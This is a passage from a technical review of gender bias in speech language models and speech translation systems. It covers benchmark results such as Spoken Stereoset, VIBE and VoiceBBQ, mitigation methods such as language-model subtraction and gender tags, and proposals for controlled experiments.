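Liu and colleagues also argue that the models had the information from the voice and overrode it, because most made few errors when voice and topic agreed. However, a model that ignored the voice would also be right in those cases. Neutral topics are a better test. Gemini was wrong on only 3 per cent of these, which shows that it could use the voice, so its errors when voice and topic clashed are good evidence that the topic overrode the voice. GLM-4-Voice was wrong on 48 per cent of neutral topics, about as often as by guessing, so it had little information from the voice for the topic to override.

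Another possible cause of gpt-audio's result is that its training discourages it from judging gender by voice, so it relies on the topic when a prompt requires an answer. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* that GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to infer a speaker's gender because of a safeguard. In the study by Liu and colleagues, however, gpt-audio gave a usable answer for 169 of the 180 recordings. Neither study tested this explanation, and they may have used different versions of the model.

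### Pronouns in summaries

The summaries focus on what the speaker said, and the pronoun is incidental. The table shows what percentage of the summaries containing a gendered pronoun used "she" (or its equivalent). Half the recordings have a female voice, so a model that chose the pronoun based on the voice would score 50 in every column.

| Model | Masculine topic | Neutral topic | Feminine topic |
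|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 8 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 32 | 45 |
| Kimi-Audio | 76 | 88 | 85 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 26 | 58 | 86 |

The topic had a large effect on gpt-audio, Gemini and Step-Audio 2, and a small one on the other two models. Gemini used "she" for almost everyone who talked about a feminine topic, including the men. On masculine topics, gpt-audio used "she" for at most about 16 per cent of the female voices, a figure that assumes it never used "she" for a male voice.

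The models also had different default pronouns on neutral topics. Like most of the translation systems described earlier, gpt-audio leaned towards "he", while Gemini and Kimi-Audio leaned strongly towards "she". Kimi-Audio usually wrote "she" in English summaries whatever the topic, although it had named the right gender in every English clash. So a model can identify a speaker's gender correctly when asked and still use the wrong pronoun in a summary.

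Gemini's Mandarin results call for some caution. A separate transcription service converts Gemini's spoken reply into text, so the choice between 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") may have come from that service rather than from Gemini.

When the task kept the first person, gendered pronouns for the speaker appeared in about 5 per cent of paraphrases and in none of the translations. But all the translations were into English, which doesn't mark the speaker's gender in the first person. In a translation into Spanish, a long passage about a nursery might influence the choice between *cansado* and *cansada*, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

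### An effect of content, not of distance

The passages in each language are all about the same length, so the experiment cannot show whether longer context makes the bias stronger or how far back a topical cue can be and still have an effect. To find out, researchers could keep the cues the same and add different amounts of neutral speech after them. They could also vary the number of cues separately, since a longer passage on one topic usually contains more of them.

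The experiment also does not show that the effect arises in the language model. The English passages fit in Whisper's 30-second window, so an encoder like Whisper's could pick up some information about the topic too.

Everyday speech would probably produce smaller effects, because the researchers selected strongly stereotyped passages. They also used only one male and one female voice per language. The two commercial models had the highest odds ratios, but both companies now have newer models. OpenAI announced one for developers in September 2026 in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, and Google has newer models than Gemini 2.5.

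*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the voice loses its influence inside the language model. The researchers tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice, for example by stating that a female speaker was male. A simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the vectors that enter the language model, yet Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 95 per cent of these conflicts.

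The researchers then blocked the model's middle layers from attending to the false statement while it wrote a free description of the speaker. The share of descriptions that repeated the false gender fell from 100 to 43 per cent. So in this model, information about the voice reached the language model, but the text overrode it there. However, an explicit statement is a much stronger cue than a topic, and following it can be reasonable, because a user who writes that the speaker is a man may know something that the voice doesn't reveal.

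### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Other tests keep the words the same and change the speaker, to see whether a voice alone triggers stereotypes. An early one, *Spoken Stereoset* (2024), uses neutral sentences that last about three seconds, such as "We were seated at the bar". The model chooses between a continuation about whiskey and politics, one about Cosmopolitans and fashion, and an irrelevant one. The four models tested chose the stereotypical continuation over the anti-stereotypical one between 48.7 and 52.3 per cent of the time, where 50 means no preference.

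This score measures only the effect of the voice. A model that always chose whiskey would also score 50 if men and women spoke the sentence equally often.

VIBE uses recordings of 91 actors who all spoke the same 12 sentences, and lets the models answer freely. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, asked 12 models to suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a story, or assess the speaker as a job candidate, among other tasks. For each attribute in the answers, such as the hobbies, they compared how often each value v occurred for women and for men. With two groups, their score simplifies to:

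score = 100 × ½ × Σ |P(v | woman) − P(v | man)|

A score of 0 means both groups got the same mix of answers, and 100 means they had no answers in common. If a model suggested yoga to 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, and hiking to everyone else, it would score 20.

The models' average score was 14.0 for hobbies and 1.9 for job candidates, so the same voices had a large effect on the hobby task and hardly any on the job task. DeSTA had the highest score for hobbies, at 45.9. Lin and colleagues describe its two sets of answers as barely overlapping, but their formula gives an overlap of about 54 per cent.

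Holtermann and colleagues found that models better at identifying a speaker's gender also stereotyped more by voice. They asked eight models which of two terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", better described a speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which identified gender with 99 per cent accuracy, had an odds ratio of about 1.9 in the stereotypical direction. When the same words came as text with a man's or woman's name attached, the ratio was about 1.3. Models that could barely tell men's voices from women's showed almost no effect.

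A speech model that ignores the speaker's voice avoids stereotyping based on it, but can use only the topic to choose a pronoun. A model that uses the voice well may choose pronouns more accurately but give worse career advice, because it can also stereotype the speaker by the gender it hears.

### How much comes from the text model

*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares speech LLMs with the text models inside them. The researchers had synthetic voices read short accounts of people, then asked questions that invited stereotyped answers. They calculated a bias score for each of 11 categories, such as gender, age and religion. When the account left the answer open, Qwen2-Audio's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of its text model, so the two were most biased in roughly the same categories. For LLaMA-Omni the correlation was 0.62. Both figures are uncertain because they are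 based on only 11 categories.

Switching between male and female voices changed Qwen2-Audio's score on gender questions by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for LLaMA-Omni. Choi and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio's design dilutes information about the speaker. The perfect classifier result from Banerjee and colleagues counts against that explanation, as does VIBE, where Qwen2-Audio's stories differed more by the speaker's gender than any other model's (a score of 38.0). Qwen2-Audio evidently has information about the speaker's gender but uses it only in some tasks.

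In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech LLMs on recordings and transcripts from a revised version of Spoken Stereoset. On average, using recordings instead of transcripts raised stereotypical choices by 2.1 points for women and lowered them by 1.4 points for men. Both changes favour the feminine continuation, so the models were hardly responding to the speaker's gender. Yet when asked to identify the speaker's gender, they were correct for 95 per cent of women and 83 per cent of men. Because the answers to recordings and transcripts were so similar, Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes come largely from the text model.

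The models also made little use of the voice when prompted to. When asked to recommend a product that suited the speaker's voice, such as a men's or women's razor, they chose correctly for 66 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men. Accuracy rose sharply when the prompt included the speaker's gender in writing, but stereotypical choices in the other test also increased.

### Multiple-choice tests and longer answers

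Several of these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score, but the order of the options can affect the results. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, asked nine models spoken general-knowledge questions and found that the models' answers depended more on option order than on the speaker's gender. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *When Voice Matters*, report that option order also affects multiple-choice tests of gender bias in speech LLMs.

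*Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025), by the same team, tested whether multiple-choice results predict behaviour on other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned three speech LLMs to choose a particular kind of answer, then gave them a different multiple-choice test and four tasks with longer answers. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio chose the anti-stereotypical option for 42.7 per cent of female voices on Spoken Stereoset. Fine-tuning it to choose anti-stereotypical answers on that test raised the figure to 99.3 per cent, but doing the same with a different test, about occupations, left the figure almost unchanged at 41.3 per cent.

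The effect on longer answers was inconsistent. Some models that had learned to choose anti-stereotypical or neutral options still recommended nursing to female voices and administrative or leadership jobs in healthcare to male voices. Each of the four tasks had only ten voices of each gender, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Fine-tuning may also have taught the models a trick for answering one question format, which is different from being less biased to begin with. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against training models to pass a bias test than against using such tests to compare models not trained on them.

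## Ways to reduce the language model's influence

Developers can change the text a language model learns from, how the speech system is trained, how it decodes, or how its output is worded. Changes to the language model could benefit every system that uses it, but researchers have mostly tested them on text alone. The largest measured improvements in speech translation come from changes at later steps, most of which require knowing the speaker's gender.

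### Changing the text model

Changing a language model's training text can reduce its bias. Swapping the pronouns in a short stretch of OLMo 2's training text narrowed the model's stereotype gap. Changing the embeddings takes less work, because developers often take them ready-made from another model. Debiasing methods adjust the embeddings so that "nurse", for instance, is no closer to "woman" than to "man".

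In *Impact of Gender Debiased Word Embeddings in Language Modeling* (2021), Basta and Costa-jussà tested whether debiased word embeddings make a language model less biased. They trained a recurrent model on text that underrepresented women. The model was less biased with debiased pretrained embeddings than with standard ones. It was also less biased when it learned its own embeddings during training than when it used pretrained ones, so pretrained embeddings can introduce bias. Bordia and Bowman penalized gender bias in embeddings during training, with mixed results.

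A model needs some of its knowledge of gender. If it no longer connects "she" with feminine forms, it cannot translate a sentence about a female surgeon correctly. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) therefore tries to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender. It uses 11 sentence openings, such as "The [profession] laughed because", with 219 professions whose definitions don't specify a gender and 26 words whose definitions do. The method is meant to even out the model's choice of pronoun for the professions and preserve it for the 26 gendered words.

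Other methods alter the model's internal activity after training. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) identifies neurons that respond to masculine, feminine or neutral text and switches off those for the unwanted categories. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changes the vectors from which Llama 2 predicts its next word. This made words of the desired gender more probable than words of the original gender in 99.2 per cent of cases. But the accuracy of a classifier that identified people's professions from the vectors fell from 56.2 to 49.5 per cent, so the change had damaged other information. A simpler method avoided that damage but succeeded less often, in 92.6 per cent of cases.

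In Manna and colleagues' study of translation, instruction tuning improved accuracy most for women in stereotypically masculine jobs, from 9.9 per cent in Llama 2 to 40.9 per cent in TowerInstruct. Accuracy for men in stereotypically feminine jobs fell from 70.2 to 58.4 per cent. The developer of a cascade can benefit from such tuning by changing the text model. In the cascades that Papi and colleagues tested, the choice of text model had a large effect on the gender gap.

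### Training the speech system

A speech translation system can learn to use the speaker's gender if its training data include it. Gaido and colleagues tried two ways with a direct system. In one, they gave the system a tag for the speaker's gender, which it turned into a vector and used as the starting point for the translation. In the other, they made two copies of the system and trained one further on women's talks and the other on men's. The table shows gender accuracy for words about the speaker, in per cent.

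| System | Italian: women / men | French: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| No gender information | 33.6 / 80.5 | 32.3 / 79.6 |
| Gender tag | 69.8 / 63.7 | 65.8 / 75.0 |
| Separate systems for women and men | 79.8 / 95.1 | 79.3 / 93.8 |

The separate systems raised overall gender accuracy by about 30 points without lowering translation quality. The tag helped women almost as much but worsened the results for men. Gaido and colleagues then gave the systems the opposite gender to the one the voice suggested. With a male voice and a feminine tag, the tagged system produced feminine forms only about 45 per cent of the time, so the voice still influenced its output. The separate systems produced feminine forms for male voices 65 per cent of the time in Italian and 60 per cent in French. When the voice was female and the specified gender was masculine, they used masculine forms 94 per cent of the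 time in both languages.

Both methods need recordings labelled with the speaker's gender, which are scarce, and the better one leaves developers with two systems to maintain.

The same study shows how a text translator can pass its bias to a speech system. The researchers first trained their speech system to imitate a text translator, a technique called knowledge distillation. The text translator got only 16 per cent of women's words right. After imitating it, the speech system got 21 per cent right in Italian and 27 per cent in French. Further training on speech translation data, without the imitation, raised these figures to 34 and 32 per cent, which are the starting figures in the table. The resulting system translated better than the earlier direct system from Bentivogli and colleagues but had a stronger masculine bias.

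Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft addressed this inherited bias by correcting part of the training data. They selected 2 million English sentences containing a first-person pronoun, half of them spoken by women. Such sentences made up 19.4 per cent of the data. They used GPT-4 to write a masculine and a feminine version of each translation, instructing it to change only the words about the speaker. In a check on a smaller set, it got the speaker's gender right 94 per cent of the time in Spanish and 93 per cent in Italian. They also instructed it to state its reasoning, because without that step it sometimes changed the gender of words about other people.

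The researchers fine-tuned the speech system on the corrected translations, mixed with some sentences that had no first-person pronoun. General quality fell when the mix included too few of those sentences. The researchers also trained the encoder to predict the speaker's gender, so that it would preserve this information for the decoder.

This produced the large gains for women described earlier and lowered accuracy for men by less than two points. BLEU, which measures translation quality by counting word sequences shared with a reference translation, rose from 32.6 to 36.5 for Spanish translations of women's speech and fell from 33.8 to 33.1 for those of men's speech. The version with a setting for masculine or feminine forms also has an automatic mode that relies on the speaker's voice. In that mode, it was four to six points less accurate than the version without the setting.

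### Replacing part of the internal language model

In their 2023 paper, Fucci and colleagues avoided retraining the speech system and changed only how it chooses its words. For each target language they trained two small external language models on sentences from the web in which people write about themselves. One model learned from feminine sentences, such as *soy nueva en esta zona* ("I am new to this area"), and the other from masculine ones. When the speaker is a woman, the decoder scores a candidate translation y of the recording x as follows:

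score(y) = log P(y|x) − μ log P_int(y) + λ log P_fem(y)

- P(y|x) is the system's ordinary probability for the translation, which already combines the sound with learned expectations about text.
- P_int(y) is the estimated probability from the internal language model. Fucci and colleagues obtained it with the averaged encoder output described earlier.
- P_fem(y) is the probability from the feminine external model. For a man, the masculine model takes its place.
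- μ sets how much of the internal model to remove, and λ how much of the external one to add.

The structure is the same as in the formula for adapting a recogniser to new subject matter, but the external model is deliberately gender-biased in the direction the speaker wants.

Suppose a woman says "I was tired". The Italian for "tired" should be *stanca*, not the masculine *stanco*. Given the audio, the system favours *stanco* by 2:1. The internal model alone favours *stanco* by 4:1, and the feminine model favours *stanca* by 20:1. The table shows the calculation for μ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, where a positive logarithm favours *stanca*.

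| Term | Odds of *stanca* to *stanco* | Logarithm | Multiplied by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with audio | 1:2 | −0.69 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Internal model | 1:4 | −1.39 | −0.2 | +0.28 |
| Feminine model | 20:1 | +3.00 | 0.3 | +0.90 |
| Total | 1.6:1 | | | +0.49 |

The system now writes *stanca*. Adding the feminine model would have been enough to change the word, but the subtraction alone would not. If the system had originally favoured *stanco* by more than about 3.2:1, the word would have stayed masculine even with both changes.

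The weights in the example are close to those Fucci and colleagues used for female speakers in the Italian test. Across languages and genders, the average μ ranged from 0.125 to 0.285 and the average λ from 0.245 to 0.390. The method therefore leaves most of the internal model in place and outweighs it. Fucci and colleagues tuned the weights on parts of MuST-SHE and tested on the rest, because no similar set was available for tuning. Small changes to the weights made little difference.

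Gender accuracy for women rose by 25.4 points in Italian, 27.2 in French and 31.0 in Spanish, to between 74.9 and 79.2 per cent. For men it rose by 7.6 to 12.0 points. These results roughly match those of separately trained systems, which Fucci and colleagues rebuilt for comparison. In the simulation where a male voice required feminine forms, the share of correct forms rose from 26.1 to 58.1 per cent. The system still followed the voice in many cases, as it would in the example if the sound strongly favoured *stanco*.

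Adding the external model without subtracting the internal one lowered the BLEU score for Spanish, a measure of translation quality, from 34.8 to 33.7. Subtraction raised it to 34.4. In French, the score fell from 29.8 to 29.3, and subtraction restored it fully. The external model has no access to the recording, so it can pull the translation away from what the speaker said. In one French example, it helped turn "faking normal" into "having the impression of being normal". This error did not occur when the internal model was subtracted.

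The method also slowed translation by about 40 per cent, from 165 to 100 tokens a second, because the program ran the extra models one after another. Running them in parallel would recover some of that speed. Another problem is that the system treats the Spanish *maestro* (a male teacher) as one token but splits the rarer *maestra* into *maes* and *tra*, which may make the feminine form harder to learn.

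Someone has to tell the system the speaker's gender, and there are only two external models to choose from. Fucci and colleagues suggest adding one for non-binary forms, but there is hardly any speech translation data with such forms. The method also does little about stereotypes of other people, because its external models learned from sentences in which people write about themselves. For women other than the speaker, gender accuracy rose only from 64–69 per cent to 67–70 per cent. The system could still call a female surgeon by the masculine *el cirujano* while getting every word about the speaker right.

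### Giving text less weight

A simpler remedy is to lower the weight of an external language model. The decision rule then favors "he" less, so the system can recognize "she" from less clear audio. But this doesn't change the internal language model. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) explains that the internal model's weight is implicit in the system, so developers cannot adjust it directly. They can subtract an estimate of the internal model's score, but this only approximates lowering its weight.

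Lowering the weight also reduces accuracy somewhat. In *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition* (2018), adding an external language model reduced the number of errors on phone conversations by 3 to 7 per cent. The loss should be greatest in noise, where the recogniser depends most on patterns in text. According to *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (2021), the best weight varies greatly between test sets, and a weight tuned on one set can give worse results on another than using no external model. Developers are therefore unlikely to find one low weight that suits both a quiet office and a busy street.

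Giving the language model less weight does not help when the audio does not indicate the person's gender, as with the Mandarin *tā*, which can mean "he" or "she", or an English sentence that mentions a surgeon but has no pronoun.

Most speech LLMs have no weight for adjusting the language model's influence, but developers can keep one by leaving the language model separate from the recogniser. *LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs using the same text models. One built the LLM into the recogniser, and the other added the LLM's scores, with a weight λ, to those of a CTC recogniser. On recordings like those used in training, the separate design had a word error rate of 5.73 per cent with the largest LLM, compared with 6.13 per cent for the built-in design. The built-in design did better on average across a more varied collection. The study did not count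 gendered words, but the result suggests that keeping an adjustable language model need not make a recogniser less accurate.

For existing speech LLMs, contrastive decoding is a rough equivalent of subtracting the internal model. *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026) describes an earlier version, Audio-Aware Decoding. The model computes its next-word probabilities once with the recording and once without it, and the decoder favours words that the recording makes more likely. Together with a prompt to attend to the audio, this improved SALMONN's and Qwen2-Audio's answers to questions about sounds.

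Subtracting the scores a model gives without the recording might weaken its general preference for "he" or "she", but probably not the influence of topic on a summary. If a speaker talks about a nursery, for example, removing the recording removes those words along with the voice, so the subtracted scores don't include the model's association between nurseries and women. It would be better to subtract the scores the model gives when it has a transcript in place of the recording. This would also subtract the topic's effect and leave more of the voice's. Nobody appears to have tested this on gender.

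### Supplying the missing information

Developers can give the language model the information it lacks instead of weakening it. *Language-free Experience at Expo 2025 Osaka* (Paul, Imamura and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology did this in an interpreting system for the Expo. The system adds tags to the text for the situation, the type of speaker and, for Thai, the speaker's gender, and it gives the translator earlier utterances and their translations. The version with tags scored 3.03 BLEU points higher on average than the general translator, but it also had extra training data, and the researchers did not measure gender accuracy.

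One example shows why general context may not be enough. A Japanese sentence about a cough has no stated subject, and without tags the system translated it as "I had a cough". With tags for a foreign speaker and a medical setting, it wrote "he coughed". The reference translation also uses "he", but neither the sentence nor the tags indicate gender. The tags helped the system work out that the speaker meant somebody else, but the masculine pronoun came from elsewhere.

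In live interpreting, the system translates speech in chunks to reduce delay, so it may have to choose between *el* and *la* before the speaker reaches the pronoun that indicates gender. The chunks average 7.8 words in Japanese, compared with 12.8 for full sentences. The system retranslates the whole sentence once it ends, so it could correct a wrong choice on a screen, but a listener would already have heard it.

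Earlier sentences help only if the translation model uses the right ones. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025) notes that translation models can be insensitive to whether their context is relevant. In the Basque experiment described earlier, adding parliamentary context without any gender information made masculine forms more common. A short, explicit statement of a person's gender is therefore safer to add than several minutes of earlier speech.

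Developers can also obtain the speaker's gender label automatically. *Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) reports a system that classifies gender from the voice while translating, with 98.9 per cent accuracy. This would remove the need to ask speakers their gender, but it can mislabel people whose voices do not match their gender. A label from the user or from an event's list of speakers avoids this problem.

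### Neutral wording and alternative translations

Sometimes the speaker never specifies a person's gender. *ConGA* (2026) found that two text translation models mostly chose masculine forms in such cases. A system could instead offer both the masculine and feminine forms. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes text translation models trained at Apple to produce every grammatically correct version, so that a user can choose between *el enfermero* and *la enfermera*. The method needs no extra components and does not slow translation down.

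A system must still recognise which words are ambiguous in gender. Offering alternatives for "the nurse said she was tired" would be a mistake, since "she" probably refers to the nurse. *FairQE* (2026), a method for judging translation quality, generates the masculine, feminine and neutral versions missing from the translation if the source leaves the gender open, and checks that the translation agrees with the source if the gender is specified.

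Alternative translations suit a phone screen better than live subtitles, where viewers have no time to choose between them, so neutral wording may work better for subtitles. The systems that Dawkins and colleagues tested sometimes used adjectives with a single form for both genders, such as Spanish ones ending in *-e*, or replaced the adjective with a noun phrase. They also wrote both endings, as in *cansado/a*, which is easy to read but awkward to say aloud. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) distinguishes neutral wording from new words and endings that make non-binary people more visible. A neutral translation may therefore avoid misgendering someone but still not use the forms they would choose.

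Gender accuracy does not count neutral wording as correct. Gaido and colleagues examined translations excluded from the measure and found that about two thirds were fluent and correct. Some used a different gendered word, and others avoided gender. For example, the reference translation of "paralyzed me" used the feminine *paralizzata*, but the systems used *mi paralizzò*, which is the same whatever the speaker's gender.

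For speech LLMs, Liu and colleagues propose testing ways to stop unrequested guesses about gender, give the voice more weight than the topic, or let the model say it is unsure. One simple way to prevent guesses about gender in a summary could be to instruct the model to write "the speaker" until the user supplies a pronoun.

### A test that changes one thing at a time

Separate studies have varied the language model, the context or the audio, but they used different systems and sentences, so the effects are hard to compare. A single experiment could use the same sentences throughout. Each sentence would have versions with "he", "she" and "they", as in the tests by Manna and colleagues, and the set would cover stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral occupations. A second set, in the first person, would test words that refer to the speaker. Several men and women would record every sentence,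 and the researchers would check, as Liu and colleagues did, that the voices do not sound more feminine when the occupation is stereotypically feminine.

Researchers should count the gendered words directly and report missing and neutral words separately. Automatic quality measures are unsuitable even when they process the recording. Züfle and colleagues trained new measures with speech encoders, but these gave the higher score to the translation with the speaker's correct gender in only 51 to 58 per cent of cases. The test also has to be large. To distinguish a pronoun error rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 independent sentences in each condition, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

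Researchers could test whether a language model causes gender errors by changing only that model. They would train two external language models of the same design, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with masculine and feminine words swapped, and add each to the same recogniser, with the same recordings and the same λ. If the recogniser writes "he" for female surgeons with the first model and "she" for male surgeons with the second, the associations in the text caused the errors. If the errors stay the same, the cause is probably the internal model or the sound. Repeating the test at several values of λ, including zero, would show how large λ must be for the effect to appear. In a cascade, the researchers would give the same saved transcripts to two translators trained in this way. For a speech LLM, they would have to repeat the speech training with both text models, which takes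 a lot of computation but avoids comparing models that differ in other ways.

Researchers could vary only the passage before the final sentence, keeping the language model and the recording of that sentence fixed. The passage could be absent, neutral, stereotyped without stating anyone's gender, or explicit about the person's gender. Researchers would then add neutral sentences that mention nobody else, increasing the distance between the passage and the final sentence from 20 words to several hundred. To separate the decoder's effect from the encoder's, they would supply the passage first as text only, which Whisper allows because its decoder accepts an earlier transcript as a prompt, and then as audio only, with that prompt left empty. If a stereotyped passage in text form shifts the pronouns even from several hundred words away, Costa-jussà and colleagues are right about long-range context.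 The explicit passage would show whether the decoder can also use such distant context to correct its pronouns.

The researchers would change only the audio, keeping the words, context and language model fixed. They would add noise to the pronoun but not the occupation, increasing it in steps until listeners could no longer tell "he" from "she". According to the decision rule, the direction of the errors as the pronoun becomes less clear would show whether they come from stereotypes or a masculine default. For words about the speaker, they would keep the sentence and change the voice, then reduce the differences between male and female voices in similar steps. A translator that uses the voice should write *stanca* for clearly female voices and *stanco* more often as the voices become harder to tell apart.
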